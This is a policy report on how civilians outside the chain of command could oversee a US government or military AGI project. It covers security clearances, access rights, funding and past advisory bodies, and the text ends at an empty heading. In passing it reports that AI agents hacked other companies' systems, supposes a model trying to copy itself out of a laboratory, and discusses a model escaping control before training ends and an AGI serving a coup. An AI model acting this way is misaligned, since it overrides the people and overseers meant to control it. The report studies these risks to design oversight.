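# Civilian Oversight of a Military or Government AGI Project

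## What a government AGI project would be, and what civilian oversight of it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks. Private companies do most of the work towards it, but a government might one day build it or direct others to. A government AGI project is any effort to build AGI that a state or its armed forces run, own or direct, including when private firms do the work under contract. Civilian oversight means that an organisation of civilians outside the project's chain of command examines the project and then reports, advises or decides on it. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States, which has no publicly known project of this kind and no outside body set up to oversee one.

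Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the US defence act of December 2025 mentions AGI without defining it, although an earlier version of the bill referred to systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That wording sets a lower bar than "essentially all" tasks, and requiring only the "potential" to match humans lowers it further. If an oversight duty begins when AGI is near, someone has to decide when that is. Because the statute has no definition, the Defense Department makes that decision about its own systems.

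On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". This has made the official vocabulary harder to follow, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence overall. Under Marine Corps guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI.

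### How much control a state could take

The lightest form of state control is early access, in which the private developer that trains a model keeps it but lets officials test it before release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the US government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department had 60 days to design the scheme, with the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence. They also had to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The 30-day window applies only to models that pass a set threshold on those tests, which are called "covered frontier models". Officials also help choose which outside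 partners receive a covered model early, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

Developers may decline. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory and a later one asked for 90 days. The signed text disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. It is less clear how free the choice is for companies that sell to the government, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* raises the possibility that taking part will be an unofficial requirement for contractors. Either way, the government can examine the model but has no veto. The vetting is also narrow, since skill at hacking is only one of the things that could make an AGI dangerous.

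A contract gives the state more influence, because a customer can ask for changes. In July 2025 the Defense Department hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A news outlet's freedom-of-information lawsuit later revealed that the military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The military has an ordinary reason to want this, since a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons is of little use to it, but the request is still an attempt to shape how a model behaves. Contract disputes can also become public, as the department's quarrel with Anthropic over terms did in February 2026.

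The government can also compel companies to help. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Presidents have also used it to gather information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Act to require reports from developers of the largest models, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. How much further the Act could go is unsettled. Making a company train a model to the army's specification, or hand over one it already has, would be a bigger demand than making it sell computing time to the army first.

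The most centralised option is a single project in which the state gathers the researchers, chips and models under one command. Its proponents usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND and a former defence official, discussed such calls in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He granted that the idea "makes perfect sense" for anyone focused on keeping the American lead, but thought it might spur China to race the United States to AGI. This is one of several arguments against starting a project at all.

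Oversight gets harder as the state takes more control. When the government gets early access to a company's system, the company knows what it built, officials know how the system did on their tests, and each has some reason to notice the other's mistakes. Under a contract, the government's requests may be secret, but people at the company still see them. In a centralised project, the state builds, tests and uses the system itself. Nearly everyone who understands the system works for the project and is bound to secrecy, so outsiders can't inspect it unless a law gives them access.

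### Whether such a project exists

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known military AGI project in the United States, though the name of one Defense Department office might suggest otherwise. On 13 November the department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the announcement as carried by Newsroom America, quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, on harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority.

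The Pentagon's Superintelligence Office is doing the same work it did under its old name. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, which relays reporting by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, lists the Maven Smart System (an AI platform for intelligence and targeting), a central data hub called the War Data Platform, and GenAI.mil, a site where service members use commercial AI models. None of these is an attempt to train an AGI, and GenAI.mil depends on private developers' models. Outside the military, the Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research with AI rather than to build AGI. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

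Public silence is weak evidence that no government AGI project exists, since a government would not announce a classified one. The flow of information is not improving either. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the department to tell the public more about the renamed office, as the office's predecessor did.

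### What people outside the chain of command add

"Civilian" is ambiguous here because American soldiers already answer to civilians. The president commands the armed forces, and a civilian secretary runs the Defense Department. Stanley, who once worked at Amazon Web Services, is also a civilian, and he reports to another, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. An AGI project inside the department could have civilians in every senior post and still be examined only by people who want it to succeed, or who owe their jobs to someone who does.

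Civilian control, in the usual constitutional sense, keeps soldiers obedient to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. It does not protect against leaders who are themselves mistaken, rushed, or acting in bad faith. Oversight from outside the chain of command is meant to do that. An outside overseer's superiors do not run the project, so they have less reason to suppress the overseer's questions. An overseer who can also report to Congress or the public can give them an account of the project that its managers did not write.

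How much this is worth depends on how far one trusts the insiders' judgement. The Defense Department stated its own in its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, which Kraus quotes: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.) Under the same strategy, the department set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to tackle whatever slows AI down. This may be a defensible policy for logistics software, or even for today's chatbots. But an official instructed to weigh the risks this way should probably not be the only judge of whether to continue with a system that equals people at almost everything.

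### A system nobody controls, and a system a few people control

An overseer might be guarding against either of two dangers. One is loss of control, in which the AGI pursues ends its builders did not intend and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Mitre calls this "a rogue AI getting out of the box". Small-scale failures like this have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Nobody in a chain of command wants to lose control of an AGI, so an outside warning about that danger is easier to deliver. Insiders are likely to be too optimistic, and pressure to stay ahead of a rival makes them more so.

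The other danger is a system that works exactly as ordered, when the orders come from a few people who mean to seize power or keep it unlawfully. Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to process the paperwork, and any of them may refuse. If an AGI could do enough of those jobs and never refused, the plotters wouldn't have to persuade anyone else. Nothing suggests that the department had this in mind when it asked OpenAI for minimal refusal rates, but the request illustrates why an overseer would want to know a system's refusal rate.

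The remedies can conflict. Training a system to follow its operators closely is a sensible defence against losing control of it, and it also produces a better instrument for a coup. The two dangers call for different overseers as well. A strong safety office that reports to the Defense Secretary could do a good deal about loss of control. Against a power grab that included the Defense Secretary it would be nearly useless, because he would read its findings first and could then close it. This is, to my mind's nearest equivalent in institutional terms, the

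 strongest reason to put an overseer outside the chain of command.

### The committee that Congress ordered

Congress has told one body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to think about military AGI. Section 1535 of the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025), required the Defense Secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other named members are the deputy heads of the armed services and of the National Guard Bureau, four undersecretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance) and the department's chief AI officer.

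The committee has thirteen named posts, six of them held by civilians, all of whom work for the Defense Secretary. He may also choose to add representatives of "innovation centers", a category broad enough to include someone from a university or a company. The committee is therefore not an outside check, however many civilians sit on it.

The committee's members must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI. They must forecast which technologies could lead there, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and prepare ways to counter them. They must also study how such systems would affect military commanders and networks, and propose guardrails, including ways for humans to override the AI. Nearly all of these duties concern using AGI or responding to an adversary's. The section does not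 authorise the department to build AGI or empower the committee to stop a project.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of 30 June that the department had set it up or that it had met, and no later report appears to have settled the matter. The department has no duty to announce either event, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed a deadline. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing on the plans.

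The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months and to report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the members may meet only three or four times before then. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and its members may hand the work to subordinates. Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that the committee could still push a distracted department to prepare, especially if Congress keeps asking about it. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

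Section 1533 of the same act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The definition of a major system leaves out anything with fewer than 500 users a year in the department, and anything still purely in research or testing. An AGI under development would fall outside the definition on both counts.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has concentrated on private companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force,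 as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes. They are also promises by companies about their own models, so they would not cover a government laboratory.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that the members had adopted a charter at their first official meeting, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

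The last of those topics is close to the danger of losing control, and some members seem to want more than company promises. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said in an interview that officials would not "wait for the companies to tell us they’ve done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches. But the first meeting took up no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress has not authorised the initiative.

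The Force's membership is a plainer defect in its role as a check on a government project. Hegseth is a member, as the Hindustan Times reports in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the findings go to Trump and his chief of staff. Two outsiders, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, are external participants. Michael is a vice chair, charged with building the system through which laboratories report incidents to the government. He also supervises the Super Intelligence Office, and his post carries a seat on the Section 1535 committee. If the Defense Department began an AGI project, it would quite likely fall under him, and he already sits on both of the bodies best placed to ask about it.

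*Correction to the section on the two dangers: its last sentence should read "This is the strongest reason to put an overseer outside the chain of command."*

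## Clearances and the legal right to see

If the Defense Department began a classified AGI project, officials could not legally describe it to an outsider without authorisation. An outside overseer would therefore need the government's permission to learn enough to ask useful questions. Getting permission takes multiple steps, and Defense Department employees make the decision at several of them.

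### How an outsider gets in

A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the applicant for a particular job that requires the clearance. A company likewise cannot nominate itself for the "facility clearance" it needs to handle secrets, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, and its sponsor must show that it needs access for a specific contract. This system poorly suits an oversight body that has its own money and no contract. The agency running the project has the most obvious reason to sponsor the body, but it may prefer not to have an overseer.

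The next step is a background investigation, which the Defense Department's own Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency usually conducts. Investigators may examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal record and drug use, and interview neighbours and relatives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* reports that, as of early 2025, the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studied how the government could recruit AI experts in a crisis. It puts the wait at six months to more than a year if the job also involves "sensitive compartmented information", a subset of classified information that agencies keep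 under extra controls. Foreign citizens, who include many of the leading AI researchers in the United States, cannot get a clearance, though agencies can give them limited access in other ways. Past drug use is another obstacle, and agencies differ widely in how much they forgive.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but it doesn't entitle them to see any particular one. The White House's 1995 executive order *Access to Classified Information* also requires employees to have a "need-to-know", which means that whoever holds the secret agrees that their work requires it. Here the holder is the project, so its manager could tell a fully cleared overseer that a review of safety procedures doesn't require the results of a certain test. The overseer would struggle to argue without knowing the results.

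The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets agencies waive the need-to-know rule for historical researchers, former presidents and some of their former appointees, according to the IT Law Wiki's summary. A new order could do the same for overseers, although the next president could cancel it.

The Defense Secretary can restrict a project further by making it a special access programme, a category for secrets that seem to need more than ordinary protection. Programme officials decide whom to admit, and a Top Secret clearance alone isn't enough. Sometimes the programme's existence is itself secret, so an overseer may not know to ask about it. Federal law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees before it starts such a programme, but for the most sensitive ones the Secretary can limit the details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.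 A military AGI project would be an obvious candidate for this treatment.

Finally, overseers have to work in rooms that security officials have approved, and an organisation without one has to borrow the agency's. Nobody may take classified material off the agency's premises without permission. These restrictions are a bigger problem for someone testing an AI system, who needs computers, software and many hours with the model, than for someone reading documents. If the project owns the room, its managers also control the equipment and the timetable.

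### What the courts will review

An overseer who is denied a clearance has little chance of overturning the decision in court. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because every job at the base required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The justices said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether it had judged Egan correctly. They reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might compromise secrets, and that a body without expertise in protecting secrets can't sensibly second-guess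 that prediction.

Lower courts still follow the ruling. In April 2026, a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, has found a possible limit to the executive's control over clearances. Trump ordered agencies to revoke Zaid's clearance in March 2025, and they did so without assessing him individually. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore the clearance while the case continued. He accepted that courts can't review the merits of a clearance decision, but held that they can review how officials made it.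 Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the administration said it would obey, but left open the possibility that agencies would try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

The government has appealed and is fighting the case alongside similar ones about law firms. In May 2026, its lawyer argued that no court could review a revocation even if the president's reason was the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). On 19 November, the law firms' lawyer was still discussing what might follow a divided decision, so the appeal judges had apparently not ruled by then (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

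Even a victory for Zaid would help overseers only a little. It might stop a president from cancelling a clearance by decree, but an agency could still refuse a clearance after giving the overseer notice, an interview and an individual review, and no judge would consider whether its reasons were sound. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, had a formal hearing in 1954 and still lost his clearance.

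### Access by permission and access by statute

An overseer that depends on permission has to persuade an official to grant access. Congress could instead pass a law requiring the project to show the overseer certain things, so that an official would need a legal reason to refuse. GAO already has such a right and can sue an agency that withholds records, though not records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A statutory right does not end all disputes, however. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has one and has still had disputes with the Energy Department over access.

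It is less certain that Congress could force a president to admit an overseer to a military programme. In *Egan* the justices wrote that the president's authority over secrets "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant", and executive officials often cite the case as proof of very broad powers. Fisher (2009) disputes that reading in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*. He points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, and that the court strayed from that question when it discussed presidential power.

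The *Egan* opinion itself offers some support for Fisher's view, since the justices described judges as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The government's lawyer made a similar concession in May 2026. When judges pressed him on what could be done about an abusive revocation, he named impeachment, elections and a change in the law by Congress, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Congress has legislated on the subject before, in a 1994 provision of the U.S. Code that orders the president to establish procedures for access to classified information. A president might still defy a statute that gave an overseer a right of entry, and the Supreme Court has not settled who would win. But the overseer would be in a far stronger position than one with only a letter from the Defense Secretary.

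A statute that gave overseers a right to "relevant" information would let the project's managers decide what was relevant, as they do under the need-to-know rule. It would be safer for Congress to list the material that overseers are entitled to see.

### What an AGI overseer would have to see

A clearance alone gives an overseer none of the six things below. Secrecy is only one obstacle. Some of the records belong to private companies, and others may not exist unless someone has a duty to write them.

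- **Training plans.** These show what the project's managers intend to build and how soon. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete, so an overseer who sees only finished models may arrive too late. Managers can call almost any plan a draft, so the right of access should cover drafts.
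- **Computing use.** Records of how many chips ran, and for how long, let an overseer check whether the project is keeping to its plans. If the project rents its computers, a company may hold these records and treat them as trade secrets, which a security clearance does nothing to unlock. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a report each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. For comparison, she cites company safety frameworks that called for new tests after a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.
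- **Evaluation results.** An overseer needs the full record of each test as well as the summary. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. She would set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for danger, so that there is time to act.
- **Internal deployments.** Staff may use a model for months before anyone outside hears of it, and during that time a spy could steal it or an insider could misuse it. The usage logs may sit with another unit under separate access rules. An overseer whom the laboratory has admitted could still have no right to see what an intelligence unit does with the laboratory's model.
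- **Incident reports.** A right to read reports is worth little if nobody has to write them. Even under Biden's 2023 order, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, companies never had to run particular evaluations or report that particular capabilities had emerged.
- **The staff.** Researchers often know about problems that they haven't written down. They are bound by secrecy agreements of their own, and can discuss a restricted programme only with people whom its officials have admitted. Unless the law provides for private interviews, a manager can also insist on sitting in.

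### What a late start would cost

If Congress creates an overseer only after a project becomes public, the new body may have to hire its experts from scratch. LawAI found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

AI systems would keep improving in the meantime. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. The table applies this to a system that can complete ten-hour tasks on the day the hiring begins.

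| Delay | Growth in task length | A ten-hour system becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (fast end of expedited hiring) | 1.7-fold | a 17-hour system |
| 6 months (slow end) | 2.8-fold | a 28-hour system |
| 206 days (GAO's average for Top Secret) | 3.2-fold | a 32-hour system |
| 6 months' hiring, then 206 days' clearance | 9.1-fold | a 91-hour system |

The last row assumes that clearance starts only after hiring ends, but agencies can overlap the two. The trend might also slow, and it describes mostly software tasks, so a ninefold increase does not imply ninefold danger. Still, the overseer could easily design its first tests for a system that the project has already surpassed.

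The clearance agency may be getting faster. In June 2026 it said that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). This is the agency's own claim, and faster checks wouldn't help an overseer who has no sponsor or whom the project refuses to admit. An interim clearance, which lets people start work before the investigation is complete, can save several months, but LawAI's experts warned that some agencies restrict it so heavily that it is of little use. How long people wait also depends on who wants them inside. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim access at the highest levels for incoming White House staff, for up to six months, which an unwelcome overseer couldn't expect.

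Most of the work therefore has to happen before a project begins. LawAI suggests that agencies recruit and clear experts in advance and leave them in their ordinary jobs until a crisis. The same arrangement would suit an oversight body, but it would have to keep its experts' access active, because a contractor whose access has been inactive for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. The body would also need a sponsor outside the Defense Department and an approved room with its own computers. Above all, it would need a legal right of access before the project begins, because if Congress learns of a secret project late, it will be negotiating with people who already have interests to protect.

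### What a cleared overseer may say

The overseer signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything. According to a government pamphlet in the online archive The Black Vault, the agreement is a contract so that the United States can more easily prevent a leak, or bring a civil or administrative action after one. Criminal penalties can also apply. The duty of secrecy normally lasts for life, and people with access to compartmented information must also submit related writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

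This is a serious constraint on someone whose job is to warn people. An overseer who learned that a model had tried to copy itself out of the laboratory could not tell the public, and if she resigned, she could not explain why. Her earlier silence might even have reassured people, who would reasonably assume that an overseer with full access would speak up if something were wrong. An overseer without a clearance could speak freely but would have little to report. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the oversight body to publish a few basic facts, such as whether the project had refused it access, without revealing technical secrets.

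A person who knows of a classified danger can lawfully report it to certain officials, including an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department or agency. As originally passed, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency bring an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who had 14 days to decide whether it was credible. If the inspector general found it credible, the head of the agency had seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, the employee or contractor could still contact the committees, but had to give notice first and follow the agency head's instructions on doing so securely.

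This route was tested in 2019, when an intelligence employee complained about Trump's dealings with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees received it only after a public dispute, and the House later impeached Trump. Zaid was one of the whistleblower's lawyers. Inside the Defense Department, the Secretary can also stop the inspector general from pursuing certain inquiries on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress.

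The second route is to go directly to Congress. Its members don't need clearances, but their staff do, and an overseer may lawfully be able to tell only a handful of people about a highly restricted programme. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 protects employees of most defence contractors from reprisal if they tell a member of Congress or an inspector general about, among other things, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It doesn't authorise them to give classified information to someone who isn't allowed to have it.

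The phrase also fits a present hazard, such as a leaking chemical tank, better than it fits an AGI, where the warning may be that a disaster has become somewhat more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protected channels for dissent inside the project, and would also extend the protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard seems right for reports to cleared officials, who can check a mistaken warning without publishing it.

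Congress wrote these laws mainly for government employees, service members and contractors' staff, so they may not cover the members of an independent oversight body. The statute that creates the body should therefore let it report classified findings to named committees whenever it chooses, without first showing the findings to the project's managers.

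## Funding, staff and contacts

A legal right to inspect an AGI project is of little use if the overseer cannot pay inspectors. The overseer also needs contacts among officials who will talk to it. But funding and contacts both create obligations, and an overseer that depends on the project for either may be too lenient with it.

### What the money buys

Staff would probably be the largest cost. An overseer would compete for researchers with the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies pay far more than the government, which caps most civil servants' salaries at just under $200,000 a year. An organisation outside the civil service can pay more if its funder agrees. It also has to pay for the approved room and computers that classified testing requires.

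The cost of oversight depends mostly on whether the overseers read the project's test results or run their own tests. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the US government on secret questions, expected a budget of about $3.5 million in 2002, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). That was enough because its members had university jobs and met for only six weeks each summer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, gives its budget as £66 million a year, which is more than ten times JASON's, even after adjusting for inflation.

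### Who can stop the money

| Source | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that runs the project | Its own officials, often by letting a contract lapse | The overseer depends on the people it criticises |
| A separate appropriation (money that Congress sets aside by law) | Congress, and sometimes the White House by withholding it | The overseer may have to win a budget fight every year |
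| Philanthropy | The donors, usually when a grant ends | Donors have views of their own and cannot grant access to secrets |
| AI companies | The company's executives | The company may be supplying the project |

A separate appropriation looks best for a body that has to criticise the Defense Department, but it isn't completely safe. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had appropriated, while a lawsuit over the money continued. Congress could reduce the risk of a yearly fight over funding by appropriating several years' money at once, though that would not stop a president from withholding it.

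Private donors can move faster than Congress, and the Defense Secretary can't cancel their grants, but their motives attract suspicion. After RAND took more than $15 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023, partly for work on AI, critics complained that donors were shaping federal AI policy through RAND. Federal agencies also generally can't accept gifts without permission from Congress, so if the overseer is an agency, its founding statute would have to allow donations.

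### JASON and its two lost contracts

JASON began in 1960 as a group of 40 to 50 scientists. Government agencies bring it questions, but it has always chosen its own members, who must be able to get security clearances. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), citing a 2006 book, credits the group with helping to push the United States to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. But advisers who influence a technology do not always influence how the military uses it. In 1966 members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors in Vietnam as an alternative to bombing the North. The military built a version of it and used the sensors to direct more bombing.

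The first break was over membership. In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of JASON's work for four decades, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members refused because they decided the three did not meet their standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract. An agency spokesperson said that JASON was too focused on physics and had failed to adjust to the end of the Cold War. Members replied that they had already recruited biologists, chemists and computer scientists, and several thought DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, asked congressional leaders for money to reinstate the group. In 2002 the office that oversees all Defense Department research took over the contract, and JASON kept the right to choose its members.

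The second, quieter break came in 2019. The department cancelled the competition for a new JASON contract three days before the existing five-year contract expired on 31 March. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) quotes a department spokesperson who denied that it had "terminated" the contract, which was true only in the narrow sense that officials had let it expire.

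The decision was especially damaging because the contract let one Pentagon office cut JASON off from all its customers. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, explains that any government agency could commission a study by adding an order to the Pentagon's contract. The department offered to buy a single study instead, without the structure that let other agencies place orders, and refused to explain why. Aftergood's explanation, in a report carried by the public radio station WUWF, is plausible but still a guess. He said the scientists were "the opposite of cheerleading" and officials no longer wanted to pay for that.

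The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, wanted studies from JASON and stepped in to offer it an eight-month contract, according to Physics World. The NNSA chose three subjects: cyber security, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the ageing of plutonium. Meanwhile, members of Congress pressed the Defense Department to find the group a permanent home, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019).

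Congress then ordered the department to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis". The department's next budget request included nothing for the group, so the House added $3 million for its overheads, according to FAS. A duty to consult an adviser does little if the department can decline to fund the adviser.

JASON survived because another agency needed its work and because it had supporters in Congress. An AGI overseer would have such supporters only if it cultivated them, and it might never have another agency that needed its work, because it would examine only one project.

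### Research centres with a government sponsor

RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) each run several federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for a government sponsor. Each centre hires its own staff. The sponsor normally chooses or approves the research questions, though researchers can suggest their own. Federal procurement rules have long given these centres more access to government data than ordinary contractors. In exchange, each centre must avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor.

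This arrangement solves several of an outsider's problems by giving the centre a steady income, approved rooms and a sponsor for its clearances. The centre can also reach unwelcome findings that its sponsor accepts. In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues concluded that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground, and the Air Force decided to keep them in the United States and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

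The Air Force had good reason to listen because it did not want to lose its bombers. A finding that the sponsor should stop its most prized project would strain the relationship much more. The sponsor reviews its agreement with the centre at least every five years and can decline to renew it, but it rarely needs to because it can order fewer studies or withhold a classified report. The centres would be an excellent place for an AGI overseer to find experts with security clearances, but they could hardly act as the overseer while the Defense Department sponsored them.

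### A panel convened by the manufacturer

A German panel on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) had closer contact with the engineers than most outside advisers have. FCAS was a plan by Germany, France and Spain for a new fighter jet that would fly with drones and share data with them. In 2019 the aerospace company Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute set up what Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020) calls an "independent panel of experts" to propose ethical and legal "guard rails". Janes (2020) reported that the panel had 17 members and would last as long as the programme.

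Airbus and Fraunhofer convened the panel, and an employee of each usually introduced its meetings. The attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include a novelist, theologians, a law professor and arms-control researchers. They also include Airbus's chief engineer for the aircraft, the defence ministry's head of the programme, the deputy chief of the air force and the president of the foreign intelligence service. A theologian could therefore ask the chief engineer in person how a pilot would overrule the software. The panel published its agendas, which is unusual for a weapons programme.

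The clearest result was an "ethics by design" demonstrator, a trial system that Airbus, Fraunhofer and a software firm built to work ethical requirements into the use of AI. Its engineers presented it to the panel at several meetings. But the panel could not make Airbus adopt anything in the aircraft itself, and there is no public evidence that the panel changed the design. The panel's reach was also national, and nobody from Dassault, the French company that was developing the fighter with Airbus, appears on the attendance lists.

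The organisers could end the ethics panel's work without dismissing it, by no longer calling meetings. The last listed meeting took place in March 2023. Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* reports that the German and French leaders abandoned the joint fighter in June 2026 after years of disagreement between the companies, though Germany said work on the network linking aircraft and drones would continue. The commercial dispute stopped the aircraft, and the ethics panel seems to have played no part.

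### OpenAI's offer to overseers

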